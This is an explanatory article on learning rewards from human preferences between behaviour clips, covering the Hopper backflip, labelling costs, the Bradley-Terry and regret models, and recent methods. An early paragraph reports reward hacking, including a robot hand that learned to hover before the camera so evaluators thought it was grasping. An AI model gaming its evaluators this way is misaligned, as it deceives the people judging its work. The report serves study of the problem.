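# Human preference labels on recent behaviour in reinforcement learning: cost and quality compared with stored data, demonstrations and interventions

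## What is preference feedback, and what makes human feedback expensive?

Preference feedback teaches a machine-learning system by asking a person which of two pieces of behaviour is better. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Ordinarily, a programmer writes the rule that assigns this score. With preference feedback, a person instead watches two short clips of the program at work and picks the better one, and a second program learns from many such picks to produce the score. Each pick takes a few seconds and requires hardly any training, so the method is known for being cheap. How its cost compares with that of labelling old recordings, demonstrating the task or taking over the controls when the machine makes a mistake depends largely on which costs are counted.

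### Teaching a robot to flip

Consider Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught to do backflips in 2017. The learner, or agent, receives an observation at every step (its height, say, and the angles and speeds of its joints) and responds with an action, here a push at each joint. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards:

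$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ an average over the runs that the policy might produce from the starting situation $s_0$. Each run produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. A segment, or clip, is a short piece of a trajectory. In the simulated robot tasks of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the technical paper that reported the backflip, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

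The policy changes constantly during training, so experience becomes outdated. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that data. Off-policy methods also learn from older behaviour, or behaviour from another source, which they store in a replay buffer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the buffer mixes data from many versions of the policy, and that reusing this data lets the agent learn with fewer new interactions with its environment. A buffer filled while Hopper trained would hold its early flailing, some competent hops and half-flips from the last minute, and a person could in principle label any of these.

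OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make the Hopper robot do a backflip. The function multiplies a term for backward rotation by the sum of one, 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a measure of how hard the joints are working, and 0.05 times the backward drift. The resulting flip was much less elegant than the one Hopper learned from about 900 human choices, which took under an hour of a person's time. This is weak evidence, because it is one anecdote and the researchers were the programmers, the labellers and the judges of elegance. But the formula shows why a reward can be hard to write even when anyone can recognise the behaviour, since almost nobody could say offhand whether height should count for 0.3 or 0.6.

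*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how reward design goes wrong more generally. Success is often hard to define formally, and a reward given only for success may come too rarely for the agent to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for things that usually accompany success. The agent may then collect those rewards without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one of the survey's examples, an agent quits a game early to avoid losing points. Reward hacking can also happen when humans judge the behaviour. OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp objects, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

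### Why a person can't score every step

Using a person as the reward function, by having them watch the robot and score each action, would take too much of their time. Hopper needed about 70 hours of simulated experience to learn its flip. At 10 to 40 steps per second, that is roughly 2.5 to 10 million steps, and a person who spent one second on each would need 700 to 2,800 hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes direct human reward as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

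Hopper's 900 comparisons, by contrast, covered about 45 minutes of footage, roughly one per cent of its experience. A reward model scored the rest. This is a network trained on the human answers, using a formula that turns paired choices into scores.

### Four ways to spend a person's time

Hopper learned its flip from human comparisons of its recent behaviour. While the agent trains, the system sends a person pairs of recent clips to compare. The person's answers update the reward model, which changes what Hopper practises and therefore what the next clips show. Early on, the person chooses between two kinds of fall, but by the end they are comparing a decent flip with a slightly better one.

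People can answer the same question about old recordings, perhaps of a robot running a different policy. They label pairs of clips from this fixed collection before the new agent starts to learn. Several people can label at once, whenever it suits them, with no robot running. But their labels only cover behaviour that was recorded. If no clip shows a robot attempting a backflip, no number of labels will teach the reward model what a good landing looks like.

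In demonstration, the person performs the task. The agent can copy the recorded actions directly (behavioural cloning), or it can infer a reward that would make those actions the best ones and train on that (inverse reinforcement learning). *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) mentions a drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from footage recorded by cameras a hiker wore. A hiker can walk the trail, but to demonstrate a somersault for Hopper, someone would have to steer a one-legged body joint by joint. The survey compares the human judge to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues add another objection, that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

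In intervention, a person sits at the controls while the agent runs, ready to take over or block an action. In 2018 work by Saunders and colleagues, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, people blocked catastrophic actions and the agent learned from each block. The person steps in only when the agent is about to fail, but has to watch the rest of the run too. This protection matters more for a car than for a simulated robot like Hopper, which can fall without damage.

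### What "cheap" can mean

The number of labels is the easiest part of the expense to measure. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so learning anything complicated takes many choices. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that simple good-or-bad ratings also take the person little effort each, but that training needs more of them.

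Some labels take longer than others, though, which a simple count doesn't show. *Beyond Labels* (2026) instead measures the effort of a question by the seconds a person is likely to need for it. When human annotators worked with sets of words, their time rose roughly linearly with the size of the set, and it rose faster when they ranked the whole set than when they picked out a single word. Asking for more detail can still reduce the time per label. This happened in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), where annotators watched two robot runs side by side and judged them on several criteria at once, so they didn't have to watch the runs again for each criterion. Comparisons in general are fewer than step-by-step scores, but Zhang and colleagues warn that each may take more work, because a person has to watch two trajectories and decide between them.

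Methods also differ in the skill and physical effort they require from people. A reward function needs a programmer and a demonstration needs someone who can do the task through the robot's body, while a comparison needs someone who can recognise a good result when they see it. Physical effort can matter a lot on real hardware. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), physical demand averaged 31.7 for people who guided a robot by hand and 3.8 for people who answered preference queries. The study found no evidence that queries raised mental workload, but its sample was small, so it may have missed an increase.

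Feedback methods also differ in whether a person must be present during training. Zhang and colleagues class preference learning as "on-line", meaning that a trainer must be available while the agent learns. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that the trainer need not be present continuously and that the agent doesn't stop to wait for answers. Both descriptions fit Hopper. Its evaluator could take breaks, but could not have given all 900 answers before training began, because most of the clips did not exist yet. Demonstrations and labels on stored data can be finished before training, while intervention requires a person to be present for as long as the agent runs.

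Finally, the agent's own experience and computing time add to the expense. In simulation, this expense is minor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates about $25 of computing for an Atari video-game run, compared with about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. A physical robot is slow and can break things, so halving the number of labels by running it three times as long may save no time or money.

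According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences uses no humans, because they cost too much. Instead, a program called a scripted labeller answers the queries by picking the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. This reward is the benchmark's own score, which the agent never sees. These experiments can show how many labels a method needs, but not how long people take to give them, how much skill they need or how tired they get. This makes the costs of human feedback hard to compare, even though preference methods are promoted as a low-cost way to use human input.

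### Early attempts

Before comparisons became common, researchers tried step-by-step reward. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave people two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their framework, TAMER, learns to predict how the trainer would react to each possible action and picks the action with the best predicted reaction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already thought ahead. Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris, with about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the actual training. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while no other method in the comparison had cleared more than five. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, after thousands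 of games.

Tetris suits this kind of teaching because a piece takes more than a second to place, so the trainer can judge each move. The second test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley. The car acts every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to react to a particular action, so Knox and Stone spread each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. With nineteen trainers, the agents still learned quickly, though the advantage was smaller than in Tetris. Hopper acts faster than the car, and it needed 70 hours rather than a few minutes. A trainer's standards also probably rise as the agent improves, so that a hop that earned praise at first earns nothing later. Knox and Stone suspected this but had not tested it. Comparing two clips seems less exposed to this problem than rating one.

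Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to two independent papers from 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* used comparisons between actions in a given situation. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, is closer to later work. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly say what a single robot should do, let alone demonstrate it, but can tell a better performance from a worse one. The robot ran a policy from start to finish, the expert ranked the whole run against earlier ones, and the robot used the rankings to estimate which policy to try next. They estimated that an expert would be willing to give between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers chose each new run based on how useful its ranking was likely to be, and got competent policies from a couple of dozen rankings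 on Mountain Car and a simulated cancer-treatment problem.

Whole runs are tedious to watch. Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) proposed showing the expert pairs of short runs that began in the same situation. The runs were ten steps long in most of the tasks and covered a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulator. The expert in the experiments was a program that already knew a good policy, so the experiments showed how many queries the method needed, but not how long a person would take to answer one. The method also required a simulator that could start a run from any situation.

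*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that produced the backflip, dropped that requirement, kept the clips short and had real people compare them. It reports about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, for less than ten times as much human time.

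## How does a choice between two clips become a reward?

Hopper's evaluator could give four answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. But the agent needs a number for every step it takes. To convert these answers into numbers, researchers assume that people mentally add up how good each step in a clip is and usually pick the clip with the higher total. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, uses them to predict the person's answers, and adjusts them when the predictions are wrong.

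### From two totals to a probability

Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score at step $t$, where the hat marks an estimate. The total for a clip $\sigma$ is $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumes that a person's chance of choosing a clip is proportional to $e$ raised to that total. The chances for the two clips must add up to one, so

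$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731 and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. In other words, people should waver over clips of similar quality and agree about clips that are far apart.

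The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use a similar model, in which the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who will win. The reinforcement learning version treats a clip's rating as a sum over its steps, so fitting the ratings of clips also produces a score for each step. The formula is still used, for instance in *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing informative behaviour to ask about.

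### What one answer changes

Let $\mu$ be 1 if the person picks the first clip and 0 if they pick the second. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted the answer:

$$\ell = -\mu \ln P - (1-\mu)\ln(1-P)$$

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 1.2 and the second a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 0.731. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if they pick the first clip and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all the collected answers.

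The slope of the loss with respect to each step's score is $P - \mu$ in the first clip and $\mu - P$ in the second. When the person picks the first clip, which is the expected answer, training pushes every score in that clip up and every score in the second clip down, both with a strength of 0.269. When they pick the second clip, the pushes reverse direction and are nearly three times as strong, at 0.731, because the answer is surprising.

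Each answer pushes the scores of all the steps in a clip equally, because the person doesn't say which moment they liked. With clips of 15 to 60 steps, one answer moves 30 to 120 scores at once. If Hopper lands well after a clumsy take-off, the take-off gets credit too, and it loses that credit only when clumsy take-offs end in falls in other comparisons. The network also gives similar scores to similar situations, so each answer changes the scores of steps no one watched, which is how 900 answers could supply a reward for millions of steps.

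People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. The 2017 paper allows for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to $0.9P + 0.05$. This makes little difference in the example, where 0.731 becomes 0.708, but it matters a lot when the clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, one wrong answer gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and training will distort the scores to explain it. With the adjustment, the predicted probability never falls below 0.05, so the same mistake gives a loss of about 3 and moves the scores very little. Real labellers may be more or less accurate than the 10% figure assumes.

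### Ties, zero points and units

When the person calls two clips equally good, the answer usually counts as half a vote for each, with $\mu = 0.5$. In the example this gives a loss of 0.813. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 when the two totals are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. "Can't compare" answers don't enter the database. This seems sensible, though it leaves the reward model without training data on the behaviour that people found hardest to judge.

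Ties may deserve more attention than they usually get. In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a separate loss for ties, the squared difference between the two clips' predicted rewards. They tested it on ten simulated control tasks with a scripted labeller that declared a tie whenever the true rewards were close. Adding this loss to four existing methods raised the average score by about 27%, excluding two tasks with extreme gains. In one of those two, where the agent steers a ball to a target, fewer than 5% of the answers were clear choices. The score of PEBBLE, a widely used reward-model method from 2021, rose from about 1 to 677 on that task, compared with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier methods as learning mainly from clear choices, so some of the gain may come from using ties at all rather than from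 this particular loss. People may also declare ties less often, or less consistently, than a program with a fixed threshold.

Comparisons leave the reward's zero point undetermined. If the model adds 2 to the score of every step, both clips' totals rise by the same amount and its predictions don't change. This shift is harmless when all runs are the same length, but it can reverse the goal when the agent can end a run early, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. A direct route of 5 steps earns −5 and a detour of 20 steps earns −20, so the robot takes the direct route. If each step earns 2 points more, the direct route earns 5 and the detour earns 20, so the robot takes the detour or never arrives.

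The 2017 experiments avoided this problem by making the runs continue when a robot fell over or a game character died. The researchers also did this because a run that stops when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that no person provided. They instead added a penalty for falling to the hidden ground-truth reward, and the agent had to learn about it from the labels.

The size of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every score makes the predicted choices more certain, so the scale depends on how consistent the labeller is as well as how much the task matters. If a scripted labeller never errs, larger scores always fit its choices slightly better. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects how learning algorithms behave in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore shifts the scores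 to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread. The paper also tried training the reward model on the true total for each clip, which seems more informative than a comparison. This worked much worse in the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard for the network to predict.

### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent on the reward model's scores. But the reward changes whenever new answers arrive, so a hop that scored well an hour ago may score badly now. For the 2017 system, the researchers chose policy gradient methods because they had worked with changing rewards before. These methods repeatedly adjust the policy towards actions that have recently earned more reward.

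The algorithm for the robots allows only small policy changes at each update, so the agent might stop exploring before the reward had settled. A small bonus for varied actions countered this. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on labels from random play before the agent started learning, to lower the risk that the agent would learn bad behaviour from meaningless rewards and never unlearn it. The reward was an average over several networks, and their disagreements were also used to choose the next queries. If an agent has a replay buffer, its stored experience carries outdated rewards, which later methods fix by relabelling it.

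### Do people add up rewards?

This method assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, which researchers call its partial return. Knox and colleagues give a case where this seems wrong. A robot loses 1 point for each step it takes before reaching a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, yet almost anyone would prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

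Their alternative is that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

and the predicted preference for the first clip is the logistic function of $\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)$. The robot that walks towards its goal has a regret of 0. The one that walks away has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to get back, so the predicted preference for the first clip is 0.982.

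Sometimes the two accounts favour opposite clips. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to hit the wall swerves and only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape loses some reward and the crash happens after the first clip ends. But the second clip has the lower regret, because the driver did the best thing possible from a terrible position. The difference matters for clips of an agent in training, which usually start from different situations, because under the regret account people allow for a bad start.

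To see which account fits real people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk the rules of a delivery game. A van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, losing points for each move, and gains 50 points at its destination or loses 50 if it hits a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, while guessing would give 0.69. The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. Very roughly, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%. Ties explain part of this, since the loss on a tie is at least 0.69 under either model.

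The policies learned from these answers differed mainly when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Summed reward therefore looks fairly safe for anyone who can collect a few hundred labels, at least in a task this small. However, the researchers collected a second batch of labels specifically to improve the summed-reward model, because it produced policies worse than random driving with only the first batch.

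Knox and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for regret. They prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, and that preferences based on summed reward sometimes are not. One example is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But a perfectly consistent labeller who goes by summed reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The Bradley-Terry model can learn the size of the prize only if the labeller is inconsistent, because how often their answers vary indicates how far apart two outcomes are in value. A labeller who goes by regret judges the decision to gamble, so their answers change when the prize passes 10.

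The regret account, however, assumes that people know the best action, since they have to judge how far other actions fall short of it. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward being learned and change with every update. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add up the rewards in a clip and then add the reward they expect after it ends. That would explain the preference for the car that swerved without requiring anyone to know the best way to drive.

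People's answers also depend on how researchers instruct them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret in the same kind of delivery game, and both groups' answers moved towards the model they were taught. When people then labelled a different game, the training in summed reward carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Although people trained to use summed reward followed that model more closely, the rewards learned from their answers were comparatively poor.

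Systems built on summed reward mostly work, even if people actually judge clips by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch, in which the network's step scores estimate the optimal advantage (regret with its sign reversed) but the system treats them as reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The mistake may therefore do little harm to the final behaviour, but it wastes training time, because the agent spends a long time learning by trial and error which action is best in each situation when the advantage already shows this.

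### Training the policy directly

Hejna and colleagues avoid this waste by leaving out the reward model. They start from a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the same one, so the probability of an action reveals how good it is. In symbols, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \ln \pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*(a|s)$ is the probability that the best policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out the discount on later steps, gives

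$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a^1_t|s^1_t) - \alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a^2_t|s^2_t)\right)$$

The policy network now takes the place of the reward network. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the policy would choose all the actions in the first clip with probability 0.25 and all those in the second with probability 0.04. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. If the person picks the second clip, training makes its actions more likely and those of the first clip less likely. The problem of the zero point also disappears, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to one.

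The test used recordings from six simulated robot-arm tasks, made by policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labelled the clips by estimated regret. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When learning from images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method with a reward model, and its network was less than a quarter of the size. In a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset, it scored 109 against the reward-model method's 89 on one dataset for the simulated Hopper, but 48 against 72 on one for a two-legged walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker's labels came from one person following fixed rules, which may not resemble regret.

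*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) retested contrastive preference learning on new datasets for the same six tasks, some of them mixing recordings from better and worse policies. Contrastive preference learning had a lower success rate than the reward-model method in 23 of 24 comparisons, though the new labels may have been noisier than the original ones. Cho and colleagues argue that its formula treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. A good move by a poor policy may lead to a bad outcome, which the learner then attributes to the move or to bad luck rather than to the policy. Their method therefore records which policy produced each clip. This information is often missing from old recordings, but it is readily available when the clips show what the agent has just done. In a test on five tasks using such recent clips, again with a scripted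 labeller, their method performed about as well as PEBBLE while using 8.8% as many parameters.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains directly on recent behaviour. In its robot experiments, each round of training begins with ten runs of the current policy. The system cuts these into clips of equal length, pairs them at random and collects 50 answers on each pair. It then inverts the logistic function to estimate the difference in value between the two clips directly from the answers, without learning a reward model. If 37 of the 50 answers favour the first clip, the estimated difference is $D = \ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, close to the difference of 1 that predicted 0.731 in the earlier example.

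The system then looks for a policy that would produce more of the better clips. Call the policy that made the recordings $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy before the latest update $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the updated one $\pi_{\text{new}}$. Over $N$ pairs of clips, the estimated improvement in value is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^1_t|s^1_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_t|s^1_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_t|s^2_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_t|s^2_t)}$$

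The ratios correct for changes in the policy since the clips were recorded. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions in a clip, that clip counts double. The system limits how far each ratio can move from 1, makes a few updates and then records new runs. Assmus and colleagues prove that comparing clips pushes the policy in the same direction as comparing whole runs would, provided the current policy made the clips.

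The proof also assumes that people add up the rewards in a clip and then estimate how well the policy they are watching would perform after the clip ends. This is easier than knowing the best policy, but the estimate may be wrong. Longer clips leave less to estimate, but the same amount of footage then provides fewer comparisons, so chance affects the result more. In experiments with a simulated cheetah, the best clip length increased with the amount of footage, as the theory predicts.

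One experiment tested SP3O on a simulated ant, cheetah and swimmer against three other methods that have no reward model and compare whole runs. When the runs were longest, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths outperformed all three methods on each robot. In another test, a program scored a language model's output for toxicity. SP3O, which compared sentences, learned faster as the passages grew longer, while the two methods that compared whole passages learned more slowly.

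Programs gave all of these labels, and the robot comparison was fair only in the amount of footage. SP3O showed the labeller as much as two of its rivals did (the third showed less), but it needed many more answers. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, it needed 900 pairs per round, or 4.5 million answers over the 100 rounds of training. The two rivals with equal footage needed 225,000, and the third needed 125,000. Equal footage doesn't mean equal effort for people, either. The 2017 researchers found that with very short clips, labellers spent much of their time just working out what was happening, and SP3O's shortest clips lasted five steps.

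Hopper learned its backflip from 900 answers because the reward model could keep scoring new behaviour after the person stopped answering. Without a reward model, each new batch of experience needs new answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest training a network to predict people's preferences and answer some of the queries, but expect this could bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

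## How much human time does it take to train an agent this way?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 study that trained Hopper to backflip, took between half an hour and five hours of human labelling per agent. The researchers collected 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. More recent studies with real people usually collect fewer. Each label takes from a few seconds for a pair of short clips to several minutes for a pair of stories. Label counts leave out the time people spend on instruction and waiting.

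### Three processes at once

The 2017 system ran three processes in parallel: the agent practised using rewards from the reward model, people compared one- to two-second clips of its runs, and the reward model trained on their answers. None of these waited for the others, so the agent kept training while nobody was answering.

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the robots or the algorithm. They received a description of one or two sentences for each task. The description for the ordinary Hopper task told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right or, if the clips roughly tied, the one in which the centre was higher. They answered with the arrow keys, taking three to five seconds on average. At that pace, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take about 4.5 to 7.5 hours. Since the study reports at most five hours per task, the Atari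 contractors must have worked near the fast end of the range.

The researchers wanted more labels early in training than late. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy that acted at random. After that, the planned labelling rate fell to half its initial level by the two-millionth step and to a third by the four-millionth. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and saved some labels for behaviour that the agent would only learn later. The contractors followed the plan only approximately because they worked at uneven rates. The Hopper robot's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

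### How far the labels went

The researchers measured agents' performance by each task's programmed reward. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on a scripted labeller's answers and with agents trained directly on the programmed reward.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the programmed reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, people had to give between one and about two labels for every scripted label to get the same result.

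The exception was a simulated four-legged ant, which learned better from people. The researchers had told them to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. So the advantage came at least partly from the instructions. The comparison is rough, because each human result comes from a single run and each scripted result is an average of five. One of the researchers gave the labels on two of the eight tasks because time was short.

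The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 scripted labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They approached that level more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a lot but never reached it. Human labels were less effective, and 5,500 of them often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. The researchers suggest that this was because people made mistakes, contractors who labelled the same run disagreed with each other, and bursts of labelling concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

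On *Qbert*, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the programmed reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the programmed reward gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

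Besides the backflip, the researchers taught two other behaviours that had no programmed reward. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, in under an hour, and a car in *Enduro* learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 queries. As with the backflip, the researchers gave the labels themselves. They knew exactly which behaviour they wanted and how the system worked, so contractors might need longer.

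### Why the clips last one or two seconds

The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Shortening a very short clip saved people little time, since they still had to work out what was happening. For longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this roughly proportional relationship held.

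Suppose a person needs at least three seconds to compare any pair of clips, and twice the length of one clip when the clips are longer than 1.5 seconds. A pair of half-second clips and a pair of 1.5-second clips then both take three seconds, but the agent learns more from the 1.5-second pair. A pair of three-second clips takes six seconds, but the agent learns less than twice as much from it as from the 1.5-second pair. In this example, 1.5-second clips make the best use of the person's time.

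Single frames did much worse than clips on the robot tasks and would have needed far more comparisons to match them. Knox and colleagues later tried clips of 1 to 20 steps in their delivery game, labelled by a program. Longer clips improved learning in most tests, although the benefit ranged from large to barely visible, and in one test there was none.

The best clip length also depends on whether footage or human time is scarce. In their theory, Assmus and colleagues count only footage, so 60 pairs of 50-step clips count the same as 600 pairs of 5-step clips. But if a person needs at least three seconds to judge each pair, the 600 pairs take at least half an hour, while the 60 pairs could take as little as three minutes.

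Short clips also suit repetitive tasks, such as Hopper's running, better than tasks with several stages. When a robot sets a table, one clip may show it placing a plate and another a cup, which makes the clips hard to compare. For this reason, annotators in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* watched whole runs.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

The 2017 researchers estimated that five hours of labelling cost $36. That covers about 5,000 labels at less than a cent each, with 3.6 seconds per label and no time for breaks. Computing cost another $25, for about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. Because computing already cost nearly as much as labour, the researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns.

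This conclusion depends on cheap labour and on a simulator. If the task needed a specialist at $50 an hour, the same five hours would cost $250, ten times as much as the computing. The estimate also covers only one training run, with settings that already worked. Researchers developing a method have to run it many times, often with new labels each time, because each agent produces different clips.

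### What labels cost in recent studies

Researchers still use scripted labellers for most experiments, partly because they repeat the training runs. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 scripted labels per run to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button, and repeated the training ten times. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need about 40 to 70 hours to give those 50,000 labels, which cover one method on one task.

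The same team also tested with real people, using 400 labels per run. Five volunteers taught the arm to open a window, answering 20 queries after every 10,000 steps. The reward-model method PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels. The team's own method did better because it started from a rough handwritten reward for moving the hand towards the object and used the labels only to correct it. However, the screen showed the volunteers each clip's true total reward to help them judge close cases.

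Other recent experiments with people are about as small. For *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labelled 20 or 100 pairs of 1.5-second clips per run. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people outside the research team each compared 50 pairs for each of two robot-arm tasks, giving 500 labels per task.

In the *CRED* user study (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people answered only six queries per task. With the team's method of choosing queries, the learned reward had a median correlation with the intended one of 0.97 on a task where a robot arm carries coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.78 on a delivery route. Six answers could produce this result because the researchers had already listed what might matter, such as path length and how often the arm passes over electronics, so the system only had to learn four or five weights. A network that starts from joint angles also has to discover the relevant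 features. A low label count may therefore mean that a programmer has already done part of the work.

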